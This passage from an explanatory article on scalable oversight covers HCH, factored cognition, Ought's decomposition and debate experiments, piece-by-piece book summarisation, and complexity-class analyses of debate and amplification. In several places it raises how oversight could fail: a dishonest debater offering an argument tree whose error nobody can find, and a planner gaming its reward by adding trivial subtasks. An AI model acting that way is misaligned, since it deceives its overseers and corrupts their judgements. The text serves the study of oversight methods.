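The loop also depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement, since a 10% improvement would be enough to learn from, however inefficiently the team works.

### A person consulting copies of the same person

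Paul Christiano also described what the process would approach if the copying were perfect and the rounds never stopped. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. So the person consults a copy, who consults further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an abbreviation that contains itself just as the process does:

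$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amplify}^H(\text{HCH})$$

Nobody could build HCH, but it separates the question of whether training in iterated amplification gets close to HCH from the question of whether HCH would give good answers. The answer to the second question depends on what people can do in short steps.

In principle, a tree of workers solving subtasks can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, answered questions about how to evaluate two tiny programs in a minimal programming language. Ought (2018) reports that his recorded answers were enough to run every other program in the language automatically. Stuhlmüller concludes that if factored cognition fails on a problem, the workers have failed to find the right program, since the tree could have run it.

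The factored cognition hypothesis says that they can find it, or at least recognise it. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, distinguishes two versions:

- In the strong version, a person can take any question and either answer it correctly or break it into subquestions and combine their answers into the correct answer.
- In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree that supports that answer. A person can verify each leaf, and can verify each higher answer on the assumption that the answers below it are correct. The person also never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

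The strong version requires the engineer judging the bridge report to think of asking about steel. Under the weak version, somebody else can think of the question, and the engineer only has to recognize that two different grades are a problem. Iterated amplification and HCH need the strong version, because the person does the dividing. Debate needs only the weak one, provided that the debaters are capable enough to find the tree. Shah says that whether the weak version implies the strong one depends on how much computation the workers may use, since with enough they could search through every possible tree. Even when a good tree exists, a dishonest debater may offer a different one with an error that nobody can find efficiently.

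Some problems look hard for either version. Stuhlmüller's example is an exercise halfway through a maths textbook. A student who gets that far has built up intuitions by solving dozens of easier exercises, but a worker with 15 minutes hasn't. Somebody would have to write those intuitions down in a form that strangers could use, and Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear how. One general tactic is to ask "What approach should we take?" as the first subquestion and use the second to carry out the answer. The first subquestion can have its own large tree of subquestions, so the top worker doesn't have to find a good decomposition alone.

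### Experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with groups of seven to ten people. In six, the groups answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds per workspace. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but a group splitting it into subtasks needed at least one to two hours, longer than a session. Ought thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and suspected the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part.

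Ought also ran a relay in which participants took turns at a mathematical programming puzzle, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four of the puzzles.

The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, so we can't tell how many of the failures came from dividing the work. Fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five attempts, which is less than 50 minutes of work. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with any amount of time, and some introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Participants also took several turns to learn that tidying up for the next person helps more than rushing to make progress.

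Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the organization's move from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. If experts can already write good answers, rebuilding them from tiny pieces has little point. Evaluation also suits machine learning better, because a model can learn from it which of two imperfect answers is worse, while a demonstration only provides one good answer.

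The new experiments used a game about music reviews. The judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge used the same method to decide which answer to trust. This continued until a judge had to choose without asking more questions.

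Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that this worked reliably. Even evaluating a short review could become unmanageable. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded by letting the experts agree to explore just one path through the tree, which makes the game similar to debate.

### Judges who see one step

The most informative of these experiments tested whether judges could recognise a bad argument one step at a time. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

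Each judge saw a single step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Judges who saw the main claim had to assume that the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It collected 2,722 judgements and focused its analysis on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

The table gives the best results Ought could get at each depth while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

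| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. In the last row, an argument failed if almost any judge gave any of its steps less than a 23% chance. Under two other rules that Ought reports, only 60% of accepted claims were true, compared with about 49% if every claim had been accepted. The results also don't show that adding subclaims improved on quotations alone.

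Ought examined nine false claims that got through under one of its rules. In eight of them, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence, and in eight a single step was still too complicated. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out from clues such as a mention that one of them is a college graduate. But the second expert had only 200 characters of text to rebut each step, and the evidence was spread across the review, so no quotation of that length settled the matter.

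True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer can spend two paragraphs making a film sound good without ever calling it good, so no single sentence proves the claim. Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but hadn't tested either.

### Models that decompose questions

Early language models were poor at finding subquestions. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 to break up questions that needed several web searches, and the resulting system answered about 30% of them correctly. Ought also trained the model on estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, for example, the model should break the problem into finding the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide. GPT-2's steps matched those of the human demonstrators 15% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

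With more capable models, researchers could ask whether decomposition makes reasoning easier to check. A model that reasons step by step before answering doesn't always reveal how it reached the answer, and may write a plausible justification for a choice it made on other grounds. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* (2023) tested whether having models break a question into subquestions would help. The stated reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it reflected the model's actual reasoning more closely, and the models still performed well on the questions.

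One plausible reason is that a model answering a subquestion without seeing the main question can't adjust its answer to suit a conclusion it already favours. A judge who checks the subanswers is then checking what the final answer depends on, which isn't possible when a model has been trained to answer directly, without producing the tree of subquestions. The subanswers can still be wrong, and the judge has to notice when they are.

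Other researchers want to train the model that does the dividing. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, argue that human decomposition won't scale to very complex tasks, and propose giving that job to a highly capable planner. The planner divides a task into subtasks simple enough for a trusted, human-level AI, which solves each one and scores the solution against human values. The planner then assembles the pieces, and an automatic verifier checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward adds the verifier's score $V$ to the scores $r_i$ for the subtasks:

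$$R = V + \sum_i r_i$$

People keep the trusted AI up to date as their values change, so their influence reaches the planner through the scores.

The proposal no longer needs people to find good decompositions, but it does need what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, which means that if every piece is acceptable, the assembled whole will be too. They illustrate how this could fail with an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. The task has three harmless subtasks: ask a person for their preferred restaurants, find one that suits everyone, and book a table. The plan works if the agent does them in that order, but the agent could instead book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then look for one that suits everyone. Each subtask would still be acceptable on its own, but the group would end up with unnecessary reservations.

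Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner may combine subtasks, for example by banning the nested loop that made all those bookings, and showing the trusted AI a summary of the whole plan. They also warn against making subtasks too simple, because any complexity removed from the subtasks reappears in how they are combined, which nobody checks. Smaller subtasks may therefore not make oversight safer, although that is the usual hope.

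The proposal came without experiments. The project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, names two central questions: whether alignment carries over from the parts to the whole, and whether the planner will learn to game its reward. The formula gives some cause for concern about gaming because, if subtask scores are positive, a planner can raise its total by adding trivial subtasks that are certain to score well. The need for a verifier also limits where the method applies, since many of the tasks that most need oversight have no automatic test of correctness.

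### Judging whom to trust

Some problems may be impossible to delegate, however many workers there are. Suppose the engineer judging the bridge report can't tell a real wind specialist from a convincing impostor. The engineer could ask somebody else which specialist to trust, but choosing that adviser takes the same knowledge the engineer lacks, and so does choosing someone to recommend an adviser. In HCH, every adviser is a copy of the engineer and so lacks that knowledge too. A badly worded question causes similar trouble, because the workers below may answer it perfectly and only the person at the top knows it wasn't what they meant to ask.

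Defenders of HCH reply that the person at the top shouldn't divide a hard question alone. That person could pass it on unchanged to many teams, who would try different approaches and criticise one another's work, and workers could ask for clarification at every level. This would take an enormous amount of labour, but HCH has an unlimited supply. The person could also be a hand-picked team with good tools instead of one overstretched engineer. (Real training runs can't afford such elaborate trees, so this defends HCH better than it defends iterated amplification.)

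Critics answer that somebody still has to know which checks to set up, and that watching the system at work won't reveal which ones are missing. If no subtask in the tree covers the soil under the bridge, the tree still looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that soil matters.

The two sides also draw different lessons from large organisations, which constantly divide problems and often do it badly. Christiano and colleagues note that copies of a model have no office politics or competing interests, and that organisations often outperform individuals despite having both. Critics think good ways to divide problems are the scarce resource, and that even small companies whose staff share a goal have trouble coordinating. They also worry that if a worker deep in the tree returns an alarming but false message, well-meaning workers above may keep passing it up. A very large tree could then select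 the most persuasive messages over the most accurate ones.

Ought's game about music reviews comes close to testing the objection. The judge couldn't tell the honest expert from the dishonest one, and handed parts of the decision to other judges who couldn't either. One strategy even involved asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between them. The judges had one advantage over the engineer because every quotation was genuine, which gave a judge at the bottom of the tree something to check. On real problems, experiments could give workers something to check, if they can run them on enough of the subquestions. Otherwise, the engineer has to trust a specialist's answer.

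## What happened when models summarised whole books piece by piece?

Ought's participants had to work out how to divide each problem. A book is easier to divide because a program can cut it into passages without understanding it. In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI divided books this way in the largest early test of decomposition as an oversight method. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire books, mostly novels, using feedback from people who hadn't read the books. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

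### From passages to a book

The procedure turned each book into a tree of summaries:

1. A program cut the text into passages of about 600 tokens, usually at a paragraph break. An average book had about 200 passages.
2. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result. An average book had about 20 of these second-level summaries.
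4. The model then summarized groups of up to eight summaries at a time, until only one was left.

The rules for splitting a book into pieces ignored the plot. Small shifts in the split points changed the final summary a good deal, even when the model's output had no randomness.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many of its summaries of earlier passages as would fit. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, it saw the last part of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. It received no summaries of later passages, so nothing on page 300 could affect how it summarized page 5.

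### Feedback on one summary at a time

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide feedback for reinforcement learning. Each comparison covered a single node of the tree, and labellers judged the summaries only against the text summarised at that node. That text was a passage of the book at the bottom level and a group of summaries at every level above, so labellers didn't check the higher-level summaries against the book.

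The reward also applied only to each individual node. If the summary of page 5 left out a detail that the ending depended on, a bad rating for the final summary did not correct that omission.

This saved a great deal of labour during training. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time needed for 100,000 labels in the tree, Wu and colleagues could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. But to judge the finished summaries, they still needed people who had read the books.

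### How good the summaries were

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads. All were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

On average, the best model's summaries were far worse than the human ones, although over 5% scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, marks that human summaries sometimes received. Many read like lists of events. Labellers complained that the model confused characters, dwelt on the early parts of books and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Summaries of non-fiction were better, and five of the six non-fiction books were among the seven with the best ratings.

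Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, partly because summaries in the tree were scored against the text they condensed rather than the whole book. A summary can be perfectly faithful to the summaries below it and still repeat their mistakes, so good ratings at every node don't guarantee a good summary of the book.

Training on the full tree also didn't help. One version of the model was trained only on the first subtree, which is the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book plus the one summary that combines them. It did about as well on whole books as versions trained at every level. This is partly good news for oversight, because feedback on short, easy tasks carried over to a much longer one that nobody had judged during that model's training. But feedback at the higher levels should have fixed the problem of summaries that read like lists, and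 it brought no measurable benefit.

The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. But they found that labellers agreed with one another less when working from less coherent summaries. Because summaries got worse further up the tree, the feedback got worse too.

### What a passage can't show

Wu and colleagues describe three ways that cutting up a book loses information. The first is a lack of context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A longer passage would have prevented this mistake.

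Longer passages help less with a mystery novel, because a detail in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30, and someone summarizing chapter 2 alone has no reason to include it.

Summarising piece by piece can also lose a theme, such as love or resentment, that builds up through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is gone before the chapter summaries are combined, which is when someone could have noticed it. Critics have the same trouble with a report that is slightly too optimistic in forty places.

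Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let labellers consult the book. Suppose the mistake about marriage has reached the second level, and a labeller has to compare a summary that mentions a proposal with one that mentions a dance. A labeller who judges only against the lower-level summaries has to prefer the wrong one. With the book, the labeller could look up the passage and choose correctly. The lower-level summaries would then help the labeller find passages in the book, and the final rating would measure how well the summary described the book itself.

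They decided against this because their models could read so little text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' job harder. The approach also works only if something prompts the labeller to look. A contradiction might do that, but a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel may not, because it doesn't look like a mistake.

Workers who aren't shown the main question are more likely to discard details that matter, because they don't know what to look for. In a small test, Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the final summary answered them. Ordinary summaries correctly answered 10. Including the question at every node of the tree raised the number to 29, but the model had to process the whole book again for each question.

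### Merging summaries or updating one

By 2023, models could summarize books in pieces without special training, and researchers began to compare ways of combining the pieces. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books in two ways. Hierarchical merging builds a tree of summaries, as Wu and colleagues did. Incremental updating goes through the book in order and revises a single summary after each chunk, so the model always has a rough account of what has happened so far.

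Updating produced more confusing summaries than merging, even though it sounds better suited to a story. Annotators marked 840 coherence errors in the updated summaries, such as unexplained characters and sudden jumps, compared with 353 in the merged ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that updating is harder because the model has to decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize. However, the updated summaries had more detail, and annotators preferred them for this in 83% of comparisons. Overall, annotators preferred merging only narrowly, by 54% to 44%.

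Larger chunks removed the difference in coherence between updated and merged summaries. When Claude 2 read 2,048 tokens at a time, 79% of sentences in its updated summaries were free of coherence errors, compared with 91% in its merged summaries. At 88,000 tokens, the figures were 91% and 90%. An average book then needed only two or three chunks, so there were few revisions that could introduce errors.

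The annotators hadn't read the books, so they could tell whether a summary made sense but not whether it was true. They could have missed an error such as a dance being described as a proposal. To check for truth, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired people who had already read one of 26 new novels for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries by five models and commented on each summary as a whole. All five models used hierarchical merging, but with very different chunk sizes.

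| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Claims faithful to the book | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% | 33% |

The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus usually read the whole book at once. It made the fewest false claims, but that may be because it was a better model. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are more similar to each other, and they were equally faithful even though one read chunks almost 50 times as long as the other's. The clearest pattern was that both models with large chunks did better on chronology than all three with small ones. Reading more at once also distorted the summaries. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's gave too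 much weight to the ending, whereas labellers had seen the opposite bias in GPT-3.

### Reading the whole book at once

Current models can fit almost any novel in their context windows. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected summaries of 150 novels, the longest of which has 488,101 tokens, more than 200 times what GPT-3 could process at once. That novel fit in the context windows of all nine models in the study, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

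A model that has room for a book doesn't necessarily make good use of it. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory, with only the title and author to go on. AI judges then decided which summary was more complete. The full text usually won, often by a wide margin. But memory won in most of the tests on *Ulysses* and in some on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is nearly half a million words long. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the middle of the longest books. (The judges' instructions asked about completeness and didn't mention accuracy, so some of memory's wins may have included invented events.)

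*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared whole-text reading with merging more directly, using Llama 3.1 on novels and court documents. Ou and Lapata measured how well the facts in each summary matched those in an expert's. With the larger model, merging scored about seven points out of 100 higher than whole-text reading. The comparison was somewhat unfair to whole-text reading, because Llama could read only 128,000 tokens and they cut off whatever didn't fit. The novels averaged 133,000 tokens, so many would have lost their endings.

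Ou and Lapata's main experiment resembles the remedy that Wu and colleagues had considered, but the model consults the source text rather than the labeller doing so. At each merge, the model received relevant sentences from the original text along with the summaries. This raised the match with the expert's summaries by another 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ou and Lapata also checked every claim in the summaries of one novel by hand. With supporting sentences, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for ordinary merging and 60% for whole-text reading. When the model received the sentences without the summaries, only 49% were correct, and its output tended to dwell on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. One novel is very little evidence, but the automatic scores show the same pattern. The summaries preserved the story, and the original sentences helped to correct the details.

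### When splitting still helps

Splitting a text reduces the errors a model makes because its input is too long, but adds errors when related facts are in different chunks. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of error. Bad recombination adds a third. For example, when workers search chunks of a long list for its second-smallest number, the answer may be lost if each returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk. Recombination is easy if each returns its two smallest.

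Researchers tested models from 2024 on texts of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the text into chunks helped with summarizing, answering questions and finding numbers, and it often let a weaker model beat a stronger one that read everything at once. It made little difference to looking up isolated facts. It failed when the model had to identify a character from dialogue, because the clues were scattered throughout the text.

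Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must outperform a single reader beyond some length, provided that the single reader's losses grow faster than linearly with the length of the text and losses from splitting don't. That length is greater for better readers, so we can't tell from results for 2024 models where it lies now. For summarization, the best chunks in these tests ranged from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, many times longer than the 600-token passages GPT-3 read.

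Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split the text. The text stays outside the model's context, and the model writes code to look at parts of it, cut it up and send pieces to other models. Unlike the fixed tree, this lets the model fit the division to the question, tell each of those models what to look for, and return to the original text at any time. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5 reading the text directly, for a system that repeatedly summarizes what it has read, and for the recursive method.

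| Task | Length (tokens) | Direct reading | Repeated summarizing | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several documents | 6–11 million | Doesn't fit | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Totals that depend on nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding all pairs of entries that fit a description | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

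On the last task, direct reading fails almost completely, even though the text fits easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. The model has to compare nearly every entry with every other, like checking each pair of pages in the bridge report for a mismatch. Summarizing is useless here because any detail it drops might belong to a pair. Calls to other models helped on these dense tasks. Without them, the recursive method scored only 36 on the totals, worse than direct reading, and 44 on the pairs.

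For combining facts from a few documents, search seems to matter more than splitting. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94, slightly better than the recursive method. The table also slightly understates how well repeated summarizing works, since Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller model to write the summaries to save money.

When a question concerns only part of a text, finding that part can be enough to answer it. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a system that used a document's structure to select passages answered 81% of questions about short articles correctly, using about a quarter of the text. This was statistically indistinguishable from the result of reading each article in full. On novels, the system answered only 56% correctly, no better than a plain search for similar passages. GPT-4 had scored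 72% with the whole novel, though on a somewhat different set of books.

A longer context window lets the model read the whole book, but the judge still doesn't have time to. Kim and colleagues hired readers who already knew the novels, and they still took about 11 hours to check five summaries of one novel. With a tree of summaries, a judge can check an isolated fact more quickly by tracing it down through the levels to the passage it came from. A model that reads everything at once could cite passages instead, but Ou and Lapata found that Llama 3.1 had trouble citing accurately.

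Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. They scored each checker from 0 to 1 on how well it identified false claims, penalising both missed claims and false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 when given the five most relevant passages and 0.39 when given the whole book. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 0.58 with the whole book, but was still too unreliable to replace human readers. Half of the false claims they analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, so a judge couldn't simply look up a sentence that contradicted them. Claims about style and intent were even harder to trace to a passage, and one reader said that "an accurate citation would be the whole book."

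## How hard a question can each structure settle in principle?

The book experiments showed the limits of particular models, and better models have already overcome some of those limits. In their 2018 proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues asked what a judge could settle by consulting models with unlimited computing power. They used an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, in which a fast but limited program stands in for the human judge.

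### What checking adds

Computer scientists count a program as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such programs can solve. A judge working alone can settle only problems in P.

NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if nobody knows a quick way to find that evidence. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if a model supplies the list, the judge only has to look up 44,850 friendships.

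Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but most computer scientists believe it is, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Leike and colleagues cite this belief to support their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. In November 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture, Scott Aaronson put the odds that P and NP differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But the known gap between finding and checking had narrowed a month earlier. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI found a method that solves a standard NP problem faster than a 1999 hypothesis allowed, though still slower than polynomial time.

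Settling whether P equals NP might matter little for oversight. Fortnow points out that the two could be equal but the method too slow for anyone to use. They could also differ while ordinary software copes well with the problems people care about.

### One more critic, one more quantifier

A list of 300 users proves that the group exists. Approving a footbridge is harder, because the judge needs to know that there is no fatal objection to the design, and the designer can't prove that by showing one good feature. Leike and colleagues write claims of this kind as

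$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; \varphi(x, y)$$

If $\varphi(x,y)$ means that the judge passes plan $x$ after hearing objection $y$, then $\exists x\,\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$ is true when there exists ($\exists$) a plan $x$ that the judge passes for all ($\forall$) objections $y$. One model looks for such a plan and another looks for an objection that defeats it. If the second model always finds a fatal objection when one exists, a plan that survives has no fatal objection.

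Letting the first model reply adds another "there exists". For example, suppose the footbridge debate consists of three choices:

- $x$ is the steel for the deck, either ordinary (0) or strong (1).
- $y$ is the critic's objection, either about strength (0) or about wind (1).
- $z$ is the page that the designer cites in reply, either the strength calculation (0) or the wind calculation (1).

The judge passes the design if the reply cites the right page for the objection, unless the design uses ordinary steel and the objection is about strength, in which case the design always fails. In symbols, with $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", $\varphi(x,y,z) = (x \lor y) \land (z = y)$.

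| Steel | Objection | Reply cites strength page | Reply cites wind page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strength | Fails | Fails |
| Ordinary | Wind | Fails | Passes |
| Strong | Strength | Passes | Fails |
| Strong | Wind | Fails | Passes |

With ordinary steel, the critic wins by objecting about strength. With strong steel, the designer has a good reply to either objection. So $\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z.\; \varphi(x,y,z)$ is true, and the designer should choose strong steel. The order matters because no single page answers both objections. If the designer had to choose the page before hearing the objection, the formula would be $\exists x\, \exists z\, \forall y.\; \varphi(x,y,z)$, which is false.

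The judge has to check only one cell of the table, but that cell is informative only if both sides play well. A careless critic might object about wind when the actual flaw is that the steel is ordinary. The designer would then cite the wind page, and the judge would pass a bad design.

Adding alternations between "there exists" and "for all" produces a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. P is level 0, NP is level 1, and each further alternation adds a level. Researchers believe that every level is larger than the one below, but if P equals NP, every level equals P. In that case, a fixed number of critics would in principle add nothing to what the judge could settle alone.

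Leike and colleagues note that basically every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", and they take this to suggest that recursive reward modelling could cover a very general range of tasks. The comparison overstates the method's reach, because "for all" in mathematics often covers infinitely many numbers, while in the hierarchy it covers only objections short enough for the judge to read.

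### Where training methods fall

Saunders and colleagues used the hierarchy to compare training methods, according to what each asks of people.

| Training method | What people do | What the model learns to write | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Write answers | Answers like a person's | 0 |
| Iterative refinement | Edit the model's answers | Answers that people can't improve | 0 |
| Human evaluation | Judge answers | Answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
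| Two-step debate | Judge critiques | Answers with no critique that people accept | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Judge critiques, then judge answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people with a critic's help find no flaws | 2 |

Each further step of debate or recursive reward modelling goes up one level, so $n$ steps reach level $n$. At level 3, a model critiques critiques and people judge the result. (Wen and colleagues call this a second-order critique, so their numbering is one behind the hierarchy's.)

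Iterative refinement seems to stay at level 0 however many rounds of editing there are, because people have to supply the better answer themselves. Saunders and colleagues think it may still be very powerful while the model's computing power is the bottleneck. They expect it to become less useful as models grow more capable.

Saunders and colleagues found in a rough test of two-step debate that a higher level doesn't guarantee better results. They suggest also testing debate on formulas of the form $\exists x\, \forall y$. Debate should have a clear advantage on these formulas, because a model could easily learn to recognise a valid objection to a proposed $x$ but could not easily learn whether one exists.

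### Debates that grow with the question

If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate goes beyond any fixed level and reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom perfect play by both debaters leads to the right answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that formulas with polynomially many alternating quantifiers can express every PSPACE problem.

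Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a very long calculation. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the total, so she has to divide it between the two halves of the range:

1. Alice says that four of the primes are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
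2. She says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She says that one is 12 or 13 and one is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the second.
4. She says that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that it is 3 times 5, and rules against her.

Alice's numbers have to add up, so a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to dispute. Each step halves the range, so 100 steps are enough for all the numbers below $2^{100}$, which is more than a million trillion trillion. The judge does some addition and tests one number. An honest Alice has to know the full count, which would take around a quadrillion steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite.

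Halving also works on a long sequence of steps, which partly answers the objection that some tasks are intrinsically serial. If Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a million steps, Alice states the position halfway through and Bob says which half contains an error. After 20 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge checks.

This works only if each step has a single correct result. In a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

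### What a tree of subquestions reaches

A tree of delegated subquestions can also evaluate the footbridge formula. The worker at the top asks whether the design can pass with ordinary steel and whether it can pass with strong steel, and answers "yes" if either reply is "yes". The two workers below each ask about both objections, and answer "yes" only if both replies are "yes". The four workers below them each ask about both pages, and answer "yes" if either reply is "yes". Each quantifier becomes a layer of the tree, and the eight leaves are the eight verdicts in the footbridge table.

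The tree for a formula with 100 variables would have $2^{100}$ leaves but be only 100 layers deep. A single program could search it with little memory by exploring one branch at a time, storing only its position and the results found along that branch. This is why trees of polynomial depth can settle problems in PSPACE but none outside it, provided that each worker is fast and the messages are short. Irving and colleagues observe that debate matches a definition of PSPACE based on games of polynomial length, and amplification matches an equivalent definition based on recursion of polynomial depth.

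Deeper trees can settle harder questions in principle. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger analysed HCH, a hypothetical process in which a person consults endless copies of themselves. In his first proof, each copy carries out one step of a calculation and passes the computer's entire memory to the next copy. This reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, because the memory has to fit in a message of polynomial length.

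Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows a way around the limit on message length. A worker who needs to know what a memory cell holds after step 5,000 asks about a few cells after step 4,999, and the workers who get those questions ask about step 4,998. Even a step number in the trillions has only a few digits, so the messages stay short although the tree becomes exponentially deep. This reaches EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. If workers can also pass pointers to texts of any length, they can settle every yes-or-no question that some program is sure to answer eventually.

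Hubinger's list also puts recursive reward modelling in EXP. In Hubinger's proof, the person grades the agent's answer by comparing it with the answer that delegation would have produced. Putting decomposition inside the evaluation in this way lets the method settle harder questions. Saunders and colleagues' ladder describes critique alone, so it doesn't conflict with Hubinger's result.

### Who finds the subquestions

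Even when amplification and debate can settle the same class of questions, amplification needs a person, or a model imitating one, to choose the subquestions, whereas debaters find the weak point in an argument themselves. The main model in amplification learns from the combined answer at each step, while debaters learn from who wins the whole debate.

Debate has an advantage when there are many possibilities to consider. Suppose the question is which of 1,000 holiday destinations is best, and the judge can compare two at a time. One debater names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists, so two turns are enough. A tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten layers and 999 comparisons. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks subquestions were trained to compete with the model that answers them.

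### Fallible judges and limited models

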